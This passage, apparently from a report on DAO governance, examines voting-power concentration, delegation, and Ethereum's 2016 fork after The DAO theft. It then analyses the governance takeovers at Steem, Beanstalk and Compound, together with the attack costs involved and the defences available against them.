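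In the public record, insider control was therefore common but far from universal. These figures omit any founder who voted from an account not linked to them and any investor who had never worked on a DAO.

### Whether concentration does harm

A large holder might use power well, since it loses money if the project fails. Han and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out when this restraint is too weak. In their model, a large holder, or "whale", can profit privately from a proposal that harms everyone else. The whale will push it through if the private gain is greater than the fall in value of the tokens it already owns plus the expense of buying enough extra votes and selling them later. That expense rises steeply with the number of tokens needed, because large purchases push up the price.

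Suppose a proposal would reduce a project's value by $10 million and pay a whale $5 million. It needs half of all tokens to pass. A whale with 5 per cent would lose only $500,000 on those tokens but would have to buy another 45 per cent. If this adds $10 million in trading costs, the whale loses money. A whale with 60 per cent already has the votes but would lose $6 million, which is more than the payment. The most dangerous holder is between these two. A whale with 40 per cent would lose $4 million and need only another 10 per cent of the tokens. If the trading costs come to $500,000, the whale makes a profit of $500,000.

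The largest delegate in the median DAO has a voting share close to that middle range, although it's a share of delegated votes, not of all tokens. A delegate who votes mainly with other people's tokens has less to lose than the whale in the model, but holders can withdraw their votes from a delegate they no longer trust.

Han and colleagues tested the model by comparing how concentrated each project's votes were with how fast its deposits grew. When a DAO's HHI was one standard deviation higher, its deposits grew 3.9 percentage points less the following week. DAOs that required staking grew 5.6 to 7.2 points faster per week than those that did not. Differences this large are hard to attribute to voting rules alone, because an extra six points a week would multiply deposits about twentyfold in a year. More promising projects may have been more likely to adopt staking.

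Madhwal and colleagues looked at token prices instead of deposits and found no reliable link between concentration and a token's average returns. There is a persuasive theory of how whales could do harm, but no good estimate of how much they have done.

Some people appear to acquire tokens with a particular vote in mind. Kitzler and colleagues found that majority ownership of the tokens shifted in the days before 1,202 of 8,116 proposals, and that such shifts became much more frequent as the vote approached.

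### Low turnout and delegation

Defenders of DAOs can fairly reply that low turnout is rational, since a small holder's vote rarely changes the result. Turnout as a share of total supply also overstates apathy, because the supply includes tokens that nobody may vote with, such as those in the treasury. Pahari and colleagues estimated that ordinary holders had about 79 per cent of the tokens in the median DAO. In a DAO with that share, a turnout of 4.3 per cent of the supply is about 5.5 per cent of the tokens ordinary holders have.

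Low turnout does not always make a DAO cheap to control. In *Blockchain Governance*, Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024) studied four large projects, Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap, up to the end of 2022. Holders used only about 5 per cent of tokens in a typical vote, and the three or four largest voters could usually decide it. Yet an outsider would have had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on tokens to change most results. Borrowing tokens can be far cheaper than buying them, as an attacker showed at a project called Beanstalk. Holders who rarely vote can also sometimes be mobilized against an attack. Indexed Finance nearly lost its treasury to a malicious proposal, but a prominent member raised the alarm and enough holders voted against it at the last minute.

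All this makes low turnout understandable, but appeals to civic duty are therefore unlikely to raise it. A DAO that depends on its members to stop a bad proposal needs someone to notice the proposal and alert them in time to vote it down.

Delegation seems the obvious remedy when many token holders don't vote. Fábrega and colleagues treat everyone who never votes as a single bloc, which they call the "inactivity whale". If those people delegate to several independent representatives, power spreads out, provided that no representative gains too much voting power. The best example is ENS, which sells readable names for Ethereum accounts. It gave tokens to its users but required them to choose a delegate before claiming any. Feichtinger and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of ENS token holders were later represented in votes, a far higher share than voted directly in any organization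 they studied.

But some delegates get most of their votes from a single holder. Feichtinger and colleagues distinguished them from "community delegates", who do not. Community delegates held about half of the votes in ENS, Gitcoin and Hop, but around 10 per cent or less in Compound, Fei and Uniswap, where most delegated power belonged to large holders or people acting for them.

It is also unclear whether holders choose delegates who share their views. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, compared what people wrote on 14 DAO forums with how delegates behaved, and found frequent mismatches. They blame websites such as Tally for ranking delegates by voting power, which sends new votes to delegates who already have the most. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they used a language model to infer people's interests from forum posts, and in most of the forums the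 typical user had posted only once or twice.

Large holders are sometimes outvoted. Falk and colleagues describe a Uniswap vote on whether to expand to another blockchain, in which the investment firm a16z opposed the expansion and lost. Several delegates who held votes from a16z supported it. Such a result counts in a project's favour on the first test, and it shows that delegates do not always vote the same way as the large holders who gave them their votes.

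### The comparison with shareholders

In *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2024) found lower participation and more concentrated voting power in DAOs than in traditional firms, where shares are often concentrated and nobody expects every small investor to study every resolution. Holders of large blocks of votes controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power in DAO decisions.

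More importantly, large holders often have more direct control in a DAO than in a company. In a company, the usual danger is that managers serve themselves while thousands of small shareholders pay no attention. A large shareholder has the money and motive to watch the managers, which can help other shareholders. Han and colleagues point out that a DAO often has no managers to watch. Its large holders vote directly on fees, rewards and spending, so the main conflict is between them and the small holders.

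Companies have other layers of control. The economist Jan Bena (2025), in his discussion of the paper by Cong and colleagues, notes that executives answer to a board, the board reports to shareholders, and courts enforce the rules. Shareholders can sue directors who breach their legal duties to the company. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it. A large token holder can usually stay anonymous, even though anyone can see how many tokens the account holds.

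A company also cannot vote with shares it holds in its own treasury, and its articles limit how many shares it may issue. Pahari and colleagues found five DAOs that had let recipients vote with tokens they hadn't yet earned. They also found that 19 of the 48 could create unlimited new tokens, which would reduce the share of anyone who didn't receive them.

Some DAOs do have these protections. Han and colleagues note that many prominent projects work alongside a foundation or development company, which a court can at least summon. Nexus Mutual, which offers a form of insurance, checks the identity of everyone who holds its tokens. Such checks make it possible to hold voters responsible, but they can also deter people. In Goldfinch, a lending project that requires checks only for voting, holders had registered just 0.43 per cent of the tokens.

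Small shareholders also have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but don't owe the company's debts or fines. Token holders cannot count on this protection. The US derivatives regulator sued Ooki DAO, a trading project, and argued that everyone who had voted was liable for the project's violations. Falk and colleagues report that the case frightened people in other DAOs but does not seem to have stopped them from voting.

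## Ethereum's 2016 fork after the theft from The DAO

The first DAO to attract serious money was named The DAO, and a thief stole almost a third of its funds within seven weeks of its launch. Slock.it, a German start-up, created it as an investment fund without managers. From 30 April 2016, anyone could send ether to The DAO and receive tokens. Token holders would vote on which ventures to fund and would share any profits. The sale raised over $150 million, nearly 14 per cent of all ether in circulation, according to an anniversary history by Ethereum Classic (2025). Ownership was fairly well spread, and in mid-May the largest investor held less than 4 per cent of the tokens.

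### The theft

The flaw was in the function that let unhappy members leave The DAO. A member could call this function, named "split", to move their share of the ether into a new "child" DAO.

In simplified form, suppose a member with a claim to 100 ether calls the function. The contract pays out 100 ether and then sets the member's balance to zero. But the payment can trigger a program belonging to the recipient, and that program can call the function again before the contract resets the balance. The contract still records a claim of 100 ether, so it pays another 100. The program can repeat this many times in a single transaction.

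Peter Vessenes, a blockchain developer, publicly described this kind of bug on 9 June, eight days before the theft. Three days later Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's creators, wrote that The DAO was not at risk (WithSecure Labs, 2016). By 14 June programmers had proposed fixes, but The DAO's members had not yet approved them. On 17 June someone used the bug to drain 3.6 million ether, then worth about $53 million, in a few hours.

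The exit function also kept the thief from spending the money immediately. The ether had gone into a child DAO, and nobody could withdraw anything from a new child DAO during its opening period. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, told users the same day that the thief could not get the ether out for about 27 days. Meanwhile, volunteer hackers used the thief's method to move the remaining 70 per cent of the fund to a second child DAO, hoping to keep it safe for its owners.

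### The abandoned soft fork

Buterin's post proposed a temporary freeze. Miners, who still produced Ethereum's blocks at the time, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. Such a change is a soft fork because it only tightens the rules, so older software can still accept the new blocks.

The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that paid for much of the network's development, released the code a week later. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how miners would vote on it. Each block has a "gas limit", a cap on the computation it may contain, which miners can raise or lower slightly. Miners in favour would lower the limit from 4.7 million. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, about six days away, the freeze would take effect. Doing nothing counted as a vote against, and people who ran Ethereum's software without mining had no vote.

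The freeze looked certain to pass until 28 June, when the research blog Hacking Distributed (2016) described a flaw in it. Ethereum normally charges a fee for every calculation, which makes it expensive to flood the network with useless work. Under the soft fork, an attacker could submit a transaction that ran a million pointless calculations and then interacted with the thief's account. A miner would have to run them all before finding that the transaction was forbidden, and would then discard it and collect no fee. An attacker could therefore fill the blockchain with empty blocks at almost no cost.

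The same day, *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016), a post on the Foundation's blog, advised the community to vote against the freeze and noted that no ether could leave the child DAOs before 14 July anyway. Miners dropped the freeze. Open review had caught the dangerous emergency patch four days after its release, though with only two days to spare.

### The coin vote and the hard fork

Hacking Distributed estimated that without any fork, investors would lose between 30 and 100 per cent of their money. The alternative was a hard fork, a change that older software would reject. At a chosen block, the new software would move all the ether from The DAO and its child DAOs into a refund contract, which would pay 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens.

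On 15 July, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Foundation in *To fork or not to fork* that whether to fork was not a decision for the Foundation "or any other single entity". A website called Carbonvote would poll ether holders, and the result would determine whether Geth, the Foundation's software, accepted the fork by default. Holders had 12 hours' notice, according to Ethereum Classic's *Classic History*.

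| | Ether (millions) | Share of all ether |
|---|---|---|
| For the fork | 3.96 | 4.8% |
| Against the fork | 0.58 | 0.7% |
| Did not vote | 77.51 | 94.5% |

Accounts of this vote vary. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that 87.28 per cent "of the token holders" supported the fork, but the figure is a share of the ether that voted, which was 5.5 per cent of all ether. *Blockchain Governance Considerations* (Buterin, 2017) puts turnout at 4.5 per cent, perhaps because about 4.5 million ether voted. Ethereum Classic's history rounds turnout up to 6 per cent and criticizes the vote because there was no quorum and one holder cast a quarter of the votes. Without that holder, the fork would still have won by about five to one. The vote is good evidence that the people who took part wanted the fork, but it tells us little about what everyone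 else wanted.

The fork took place at block 1,920,000 on 20 July. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 per cent of miners followed it. Within six hours investors had withdrawn about 43 per cent of the money, according to CoinDesk.

According to *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), written for Ethereum's official records, the fork left the protocol's rules unchanged and made a single "irregular state change", transferring the balances of a list of accounts. People often call the fork a rollback, which is misleading because a rollback would have cancelled every transaction since the theft, including those of people who had nothing to do with The DAO. The theft is still visible in the older blocks.

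### Who decided

The DAO's voting system played no part in recovering the stolen money. The DAO's members had not approved a fix before the theft, and afterwards they depended on the people who ran Ethereum, the blockchain it was built on.

Among those people, the core developers and the Foundation had the most influence. They chose the options, wrote the code, set the timetable and picked a poll that few people had time to notice. The news site Quartz, in a July 2016 passage preserved by InterPARES Trust, described the core developers as making the new version "unilaterally", after which miners, exchanges and applications had to choose a side. The default setting also favored the fork, because anyone who installed the standard update got it, while objectors had to find and switch on an option to refuse it. Few users could judge the code themselves, which the Atlanta Fed has pointed out is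 a general problem with blockchains, so most were in effect deciding whether to trust the developers who wrote it.

But the developers could not force anyone to follow them. Miners had refused the soft fork, though on the developers' advice, and if enough of them had also refused the hard fork, it would have had very little computing power. Exchanges decided whether coins on the old blockchain would have a market price. Many people expected that blockchain to disappear within hours, but some miners kept it going, and Poloniex, then the largest exchange for ether, listed its coins. Other exchanges followed, and the old blockchain took the name Ethereum Classic.

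Ordinary users had the final choice, but they did not make it independently. New rules are worth little to someone who adopts them alone, so people watch for a signal of what others will do. In his 2017 essay, Buterin compared governance to raising a coloured flag that tells everyone when to move. This would explain why a poll with a turnout of 5.5 per cent had so much influence, since it gave miners, exchanges and users a reason to expect one another to accept the fork.

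Effective control therefore lay mostly with a small group of developers, as long as they avoided a proposal that miners and exchanges would refuse.

### The argument over the fork

Supporters of the fork argued that the network could return money stolen from thousands of people without taking anything from bystanders. They also argued that because nobody had to accept the new version, its adoption by most people was evidence of consent.

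Adoption is weaker evidence of consent than it looks, because a user who disliked the fork but expected exchanges and merchants to accept it had a strong reason to go along. Supporters could reply that every shared standard puts pressure on people to conform, and that the objectors ended up with a working blockchain that kept the old balances. The losing side in an election rarely gets that much. This is a good answer to the charge of coercion, but adoption by 85 per cent of miners still doesn't show that 85 per cent of users had thought about the question and agreed.

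Opponents of the fork cited The DAO's own terms, under which its code "controls and sets forth all terms". They argued that investors who had agreed to be bound by the code had also accepted its mistakes. The strongest reply is that these terms bound only The DAO's investors, and that miners and other users had never promised to keep processing a thief's transactions.

That reply does not address the complaint about favouritism. A change to a blockchain's rules usually applies to everyone, but this one applied to a list of accounts. *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) reports that critics were especially troubled that some of the influential people lobbying for the fork had invested in The DAO and stood to get their money back. Supporters could say that the theft affected everyone because the fund held so much of all ether, and that prominent Ethereum developers with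 no stake in it would have been hard to find. Both points are fair, but they imply that a project has to be large and well connected to be rescued, since someone who lost ten ether to a similar bug had no prospect of a fork.

The 2019 paper on crypto-asset offerings also raises the question of who would be responsible if people voted for a fork because of false information, since nobody can technically undo the decision. Ethereum had no appeals procedure for such a case.

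### Why the rescue was possible

The theft took hours, but the rescue took 33 days, six days longer than the 27-day delay. The rescuers still had time because, as Hacking Distributed had noted, the thief could only start the process of withdrawing the ether when the delay ended. Morris reported that on Ethereum Classic, where the fork did not apply, the thief was able to sell some of the coins by the beginning of September, about eleven weeks after the theft. The rescuers had much more than 27 days largely through luck, since the opening period was meant to let a new child DAO gather members and delayed the thief as a side effect.

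The loss was also unusually easy to see and put right. Anyone could look up the account that held the stolen ether, and The DAO's token balances showed who was owed money and how much. The stolen ether had not yet passed to anyone else, so the developers could move it without hurting someone who had accepted it in good faith.

Finally, Ethereum was ten days short of its first birthday when it forked. A few well-known developers could reach most of the important miners and exchanges through a blog, and enough people trusted them to install an update at short notice. Gabriel Shapiro, a crypto lawyer, argued in The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* that the episode strengthened Ethereum's community, while other blockchains had either never faced a similar test or been divided by one. He may be right about Ethereum, but the episode still drove a minority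 away.

A much larger theft in 2025 shows how much these conditions depended on when The DAO theft happened. Hackers took more than 401,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit, according to DL News' *Bybit's $1.5bn loss rekindles Ethereum blockchain rollback chatter, critics say unlikely*. The dollar value was about 28 times that of The DAO theft. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, suggested that a community vote might be the way to decide whether to reverse the theft.

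Ethereum did not reverse the Bybit theft. Sherwood News quoted Tim Beiko, an Ethereum core developer, who called the idea "technically intractable", and Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs, who warned that reversing transactions would disrupt lending services, other applications and the bridges that connect Ethereum to other blockchains. Blockworks' *The Ethereum 'rollback' idea was a joke* argued that nobody serious in the Ethereum community had proposed it. No waiting period held Bybit's ether in place. Once a thief has traded stolen coins through several services, a reversal takes money from the people on the other side of those trades. Reversal would not work for a stolen AI model, because there is no shared record of balances that could be changed to make a copy disappear.

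### Forking as a form of accountability

If users can leave and take a copy of the blockchain with them, its leaders have to persuade them to stay. The events of 2016 give this argument some support. The Foundation held polls it was not legally obliged to hold, and its own software included an option to refuse the fork. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, published six days after the split, Buterin (2016) wrote that the Foundation would put its resources into the new blockchain but had never opposed other people running the code on their own. He also gave instructions for using coins on the old blockchain safely.

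Forking did much less to hold particular people responsible. It did not punish anyone for The DAO's faulty code or for the assurance that the money was safe. The SEC (2017), the US securities regulator, examined the sale a year later and concluded that DAO tokens were securities. It warned the industry but brought no charges. Leaders also have little to fear from a fork unless many people object to the same decision at the same time and can agree on where to go. Users of the Steem network later did this when they left a hostile buyer and founded Hive.

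Individual holders gave up little by leaving, because anyone who had ether before the split could sell their coins on whichever blockchain they liked less. By September 2016 all the coins on Ethereum Classic were worth $119 million, about a ninth of the value of Ethereum's coins at the time of the fork. The thief still had about 5 per cent of the Ethereum Classic coins, worth around $7 million by Morris's estimate.

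People who wanted to build on the old blockchain faced much greater difficulties. The Foundation kept the Ethereum name and, by Ethereum Classic's account, the money it had raised for development. Until January 2017, a payment on one blockchain could also be valid on the other, so someone could copy it to the other blockchain and move coins the owner had meant to keep. Owners had to separate their two sets of coins to prevent this.

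Security was a more lasting problem for Ethereum Classic. Anyone who controls most of a blockchain's mining power can rewrite its recent blocks and spend the same coins twice, and this is easier when fewer people mine. Some supporters of the fork set up a mining pool to attack Ethereum Classic this way, but gave up when Ethereum Classic grew too large. Other attackers succeeded once in 2019 and three times in 2020, by the project's own count. Four of the project's development teams also closed or moved on, one of them after the community rejected its plan for a common treasury.

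Ethereum Classic has nevertheless survived for more than ten years, and it became useful to people who had no part in the original dispute. In 2022 Ethereum prepared to replace its miners with validators, which would end the miners' income. *Prices of Ethereum's original coin soar as crypto miners flock to ETC* (Hetzner, 2022) reported that many miners were moving to Ethereum Classic, where they could keep using their machines.

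## Steem, Beanstalk and Compound: control taken with bought, borrowed and customers' tokens

The thief who robbed The DAO exploited a programming mistake. Three later attackers took control of crypto projects by winning votes: Justin Sun at Steem in 2020, an unidentified borrower at Beanstalk in 2022, and a trader known as Humpy at Compound in 2024. Humpy's group bought most of its tokens, while Sun and the borrower won with tokens that mostly belonged to other people.

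### Steem: votes cast with customers' deposits

Steem is a blockchain for social media. Its best-known application, Steemit, resembles Reddit, except that popular posts earn coins. People who stake coins can vote for the 20 operators, called witnesses, who add new blocks to the chain. Any 17 of the 20 can change the network's rules. Withdrawing staked coins takes 13 weeks.

Steemit Inc., the company behind the network, had mined a large stake for itself at the start, about 20 per cent of all coins according to *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The company had promised to spend these coins on developing Steem and never to vote with them. In February 2020 Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought Steemit Inc. and its coins.

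Ten days later the witnesses installed a soft fork that stopped five company accounts from voting or moving their coins. In the Steem community's *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, they called this a temporary and reversible way to turn an old promise into code. In the comments, one user asked for an end date, since without one "temporary" could mean forever. Another thought the witnesses didn't need to stop Sun from moving coins, because the 13-week withdrawal would give them plenty of warning. A supporter of the fork replied that even one week's worth of withdrawn coins would make Sun one of the largest voters on the network.

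Several users asked who would invest in a network where twenty people could freeze a stake somebody had just bought. The question was fair because, although the witnesses had won elections, coin holders never voted on the freeze, and it protected the witnesses' own seats as well as the network.

On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked more than 42 million STEEM and used it to vote for Sun's candidates, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. In *HF 22.5*, the Steem user apshamilton counted 32 million from Binance, 10 million from Huobi and 2.2 million from Poloniex, and identified the coins as customers' deposits. Li and colleagues found that all twenty witnesses lost their seats within an hour. Their replacements promptly lifted the freeze.

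The exchanges could fill every seat because each account can vote for up to 30 candidates and gives its full weight to each. If one bloc has 42 million coins and its opponents have 40 million, each of the bloc's candidates gets 42 million votes and each opposing candidate gets 40 million, so the bloc wins all twenty seats with 51 per cent of the coins.

If each coin could support only one candidate, the bloc would have to divide its coins among the 17 candidates it needs, giving each about 2.5 million. Its opponents could put 10 million behind each of four candidates and hold the bloc to 16 seats. To win 17, the bloc would need more than 170 million coins, over four times as many as its opponents. *Centralized Decentralization* (Jeong, 2020) found that allowing fewer votes per account makes a takeover more expensive, but only up to a point. In this example, a limit of four votes per account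 protects the network as well as a limit of one.

Changpeng Zhao, then chief executive of Binance, said he had approved the change in advance because he thought it was a routine upgrade. According to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020), Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes. Steemit's lead blockchain developer and head of communications resigned. Sun's side called the witnesses' freeze "criminal and illegal" and promised to hand back control after four to six weeks. It also planned an emergency change to the withdrawal rules, because staking had locked up coins belonging to the exchanges' customers for 13 weeks.

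Buterin called the episode a "de facto bribe attack", in which exchanges gain people's votes by offering them a convenient place to keep their coins. DSHR's Blog (2020) cited his earlier warning that one exchange might come to hold 70 per cent of the coins staked on a network. His description fits even if Zhao was telling the truth, because an exchange owes its customers a fixed number of coins, whatever they are worth, and so can cast a careless or harmful vote without bearing the loss. The exchanges voted with customers' coins worth more than $8 million, at roughly 20 cents each.

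On 20 March the old witnesses and many users left for Hive, a new blockchain that copied Steem's history but left out the company's stake. Li and colleagues found that voting power was more widely spread on Hive than on Steem after the takeover, but less widely than on Steem before the takeover. Over the following year, Steem's witnesses missed about 360 more blocks a day than Hive's.

Hive was a more successful exit than would be possible for a lending project like MakerDAO, probably because Steem's main asset was its community. The fork could copy the posts, and the people who wrote them could move to the new chain.

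Those who left still had coins on Steem, where Sun's witnesses now made the rules. The new witnesses announced their own freeze in another *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*. One user replied, "How can you guarantee that my funds will not be frozen?" In May 2020 the new witnesses went further and used a hard fork to take coins from some of their opponents' accounts. The old witnesses had frozen one buyer's stake to keep a promise, which is easier to defend than confiscating critics' savings. But both groups used the same power over other people's property, and neither asked coin holders to approve its use.

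### Beanstalk: a majority for one transaction

Beanstalk issued a coin that was supposed to stay worth $1. People who deposited assets received votes in proportion to their deposits. In an emergency, a two-thirds majority could carry out a proposal immediately if it had been public for 24 hours.

The attacker got this majority with a flash loan, which requires no collateral. A transaction on Ethereum can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. A lending contract can therefore lend a large sum in the first step and check in the last that the borrower has repaid it with a fee. If not, the whole transaction fails and the lender still has the money. The lender takes no credit risk, and the borrower needs only enough money for the fees.

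The attacker first made a small deposit and published a proposal presented as a donation to Ukraine, but its code would send Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. On 17 April 2022, after the 24 hours had passed, the attacker used a single transaction with more than twenty steps to borrow about $1 billion, deposit the money to obtain votes, trigger the emergency function with those votes, take the assets and repay the loan. Estimates of the attacker's share of the votes range from 67 per cent to 80 per cent, the figure given in *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025).

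The blockchain security firm CertiK put Beanstalk's loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million in *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) reports a profit of more than $180 million, apparently because it counts Beanstalk's entire loss as the attacker's gain.

Beanstalk's leaders admitted that their way of counting votes could not withstand a flash loan, according to The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack*. The firm Omniscia had audited the project, but said the code that failed was different from the code it had checked. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reported that Beanstalk's developers disputed this. The project resorted to offering the thief a bounty for returning 90 per cent of the money (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*).

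Beanstalk's 24-hour delay came too early. Anyone could read the proposal during that time, but nobody could see who would vote for it because the attacker's votes did not exist until the final transaction. A DAO needs a delay between acquiring a vote and using it, and another between a decision and its effect. The first prevents voting with a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction. The second gives everyone else a chance to respond.

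Beanstalk's emergency procedure had neither. It also required no human judgement, so the contract would execute a proposal from any account with enough votes, whether or not there was a real emergency. Afterwards the project gave a multisig control over what the code could do, so its members went back to trusting a few named key holders.

### Compound: a vote won in the last half hour

Compound, a large lending project, had both of these delays. Token holders had at least two days to review a proposal and about three days to vote on it. A successful proposal then waited two more days in a timelock. Compound counted the votes each account had when voting began, so nobody could borrow tokens during a vote and use them in it.

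*When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) found that a small group of delegates controlled most of the votes in Compound, but judged them unlikely to propose anything hostile to users. That may well have been right, but the trouble came from accounts that had never taken part in Compound's governance.

Humpy was already known for a dispute at Balancer, where token holders had voted to shut down a pool that paid him generously. In 2024 he and a group called the Golden Boys wanted Compound to invest some of its own token, COMP, in their product, goldCOMP. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the three votes.

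| Proposal | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 247, May | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 279, July | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 289, July | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

Proposal 289 was for about $24 million, more than five times as much as the two that had failed, and it passed by fewer than 49,000 votes. Thirty-four minutes before voting ended, it had about 118,600 votes in favour, almost exactly the losing total from earlier that month. Another 563,591 votes in favour then came in, the last eight minutes before the deadline. This tactic, called vote sniping, left opponents who thought they had already won no time to bring in more votes.

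Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 accounts, which together held only 853 COMP at the end of March. Over the next four months, the accounts received 563,790 COMP through four exchanges and borrowed another 118,089 from Compound. Forum members had noticed the accumulation but estimated it at about 325,000 COMP. They could see the tokens on the public blockchain, but not which accounts were acting together. According to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*, Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, publicly connected several of the accounts.

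Humpy's side could say that it had bought most of its tokens on the open market and won under the published rules. *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the proposal preserved on Tally, describes a one-year investment. The COMP would go into a contract that the Golden Boys could use only for a few listed actions, and they would need the DAO's permission to invest the COMP or withdraw it from the investment.

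These limits make "theft" too simple a description, but they offered less protection than they seemed to. The proposal granted the permission to invest, and any later permission would come from another Compound vote, which Humpy's group had just shown it could win. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reported estimates that the grant could give Humpy enough COMP to influence future votes. If the group could have voted with all 499,000 tokens, it would have had about 1.18 million votes, far more than opponents had cast in any of the three votes.

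Compound's delegates used the two-day timelock to propose emergency measures, including one that would put a community multisig in charge of the timelock. None of these measures could stop Proposal 289, because nobody at Compound had the authority to cancel a proposal that had passed. The two sides therefore negotiated a deal in which Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal and Compound agreed to create a product that would pay 30 per cent of its reserves each year to people who staked COMP, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024). The DAO would control the product, and every COMP holder could take part, but Humpy's group would receive a large share of the payments if it staked its tokens.

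In August, token holders voted 1,398,783 to 0 to let a guardian cancel proposals. That was more than twice the number of votes cast against Proposal 289. Compound's token holders had enough votes to defeat Humpy then, but did not cast them in time.

### What control costs

Such an attack is profitable when the votes cost less than what they control. The tokens' market price is a poor guide to that cost, because the attacker may still have the tokens afterwards or may never have owned them.

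Ana's lending DAO illustrates the difference. Delegates hold one million votes. Suppose its tokens trade at $2 and its treasury holds $3 million in ether. To outvote all the delegates, an attacker needs just over a million tokens. Buying that many would push up the price, say to an average of $2.50, and the tokens would probably be worthless after the theft.

| Source of a million votes | Cost to the attacker | Profit from taking $3 million |
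|---|---|---|
| Tokens the attacker buys | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Tokens borrowed for ten days at 10 per cent a year | About $5,500 | About $2.99 million |
| Tokens that customers left with the attacker | Nothing | $3 million |

The buyer loses $2.5 million when the tokens collapse, so a slightly smaller treasury would not be worth stealing. A borrower returns the same number of tokens, so the lender bears the loss. An exchange that votes with its customers' deposits is in much the same position as the borrower, but pays no interest.

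Low turnout makes this cheaper. If delegates cast only 400,000 votes against the proposal, the buyer needs about 400,000 tokens, which cost $1 million, and makes a profit of $2 million.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) compared the treasuries of 26 DAOs with the value of their delegated votes as of March 2024. They excluded each project's own tokens from its treasury, since these would lose their value in an attack. Ampleforth's remaining treasury was worth about five times its delegated votes, while Gitcoin's was worth 41 per cent of its delegated votes and ENS's 10 per cent. The researchers point out that existing voters may have a reason to attack once the treasury is worth more than half the delegated votes, because a bare majority could then divide it and gain more than their tokens were worth.

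Attackers can't always find enough tokens to buy. In the same study, no DAO had as many tokens for sale on Uniswap as it had delegated votes. This gives only limited protection, because attackers can also buy tokens on centralized exchanges. The supply of COMP on Uniswap was only about 15 per cent of the votes in a typical Compound decision, but Humpy's group acquired enough elsewhere in four months.

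Comparing the price of the votes with the size of the grant can also mislead, because an attacker can keep or resell the tokens it bought. In Compound's case, the tokens behind Proposal 289 were worth nearly $33 million at about $48 per COMP, and the grant was worth $24 million. The group had borrowed almost $6 million of the tokens and bought the other $27 million worth. Because the grant was only part of the treasury, the token could keep most of its value after the attack. If the price had fallen by a tenth, the group would have lost about $2.7 million on the tokens it had bought, and the grant would still have been worth more than $21 million.

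Owning tokens therefore restrains an attacker who wants to destroy a project much more than one who wants to exploit it for years. Borrowing tokens hardly restrains either. Feichtinger and colleagues report that in early 2022 Sun seems to have borrowed a large amount of MakerDAO's token to sway a vote, but returned it after people noticed. A similar attempt at Compound failed days later.

### Whether delays and snapshots are enough

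Defenders of token voting can reasonably say that the Beanstalk attack is out of date, because most DAOs now take a snapshot of everyone's voting power before voting begins. A flash loan taken out and repaid in a single later transaction therefore supplies no votes.

A snapshot does not stop somebody who has the tokens when it is taken. Han, Lee and Li (2025) make this point in *A Review of DAO Governance* about both off-chain polls and votes on the blockchain. An ordinary loan can last for days, and a buyer can hold the tokens for as long as necessary. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes counting how long people have held their tokens as well as how many they have. If votes depended on average holdings over 30 days, somebody who borrowed 900,000 tokens for one day would get 30,000 votes, which would make short loans nearly useless. Humpy's group would have lost much less of its voting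 power, because it bought its tokens over four months.

Last-minute voting is easier to prevent. On the final day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Either rule would have given Compound's other holders time to respond to the votes that arrived in the last half hour. Pahari and colleagues studied 48 DAOs and found such protection only in these four.

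The same researchers found that nine DAOs with on-chain voting carried out decisions with no delay and that 15 DAOs had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Seven, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, had all three weaknesses Humpy exploited: tokens that anyone could buy and vote with, no protection against vote sniping, and nobody with a veto. The researchers chose their DAOs in May 2024, and some may have changed their rules since, but these are among the best-known organizations in the field, and the remedies were already publicly known.

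Of the remedies, a veto has the best record but is also the least decentralized. Pahari and colleagues identified ten attacks in which somebody acquired tokens to take over a DAO. In each of the five that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Venus, another lending project, a majority of votes supported a proposal to take over the treasury, and the veto holder cancelled it. A veto still depends on its holder paying attention, and Yuan Finance's veto holder let a malicious proposal through.

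Ordinary voters sometimes win without a veto, as they did against the first attacker at Indexed Finance. But six days later, according to Feichtinger and colleagues, another attacker arrived with more tokens than the defenders could outvote. The community's only remaining defense was an earlier proposal that would lock the funds away forever. Neither side wanted that, and the attacker eventually accepted about $10,000 to withdraw. Like the settlement at Compound, the payment protected the treasury but rewarded somebody who had threatened it, which may encourage others to try.

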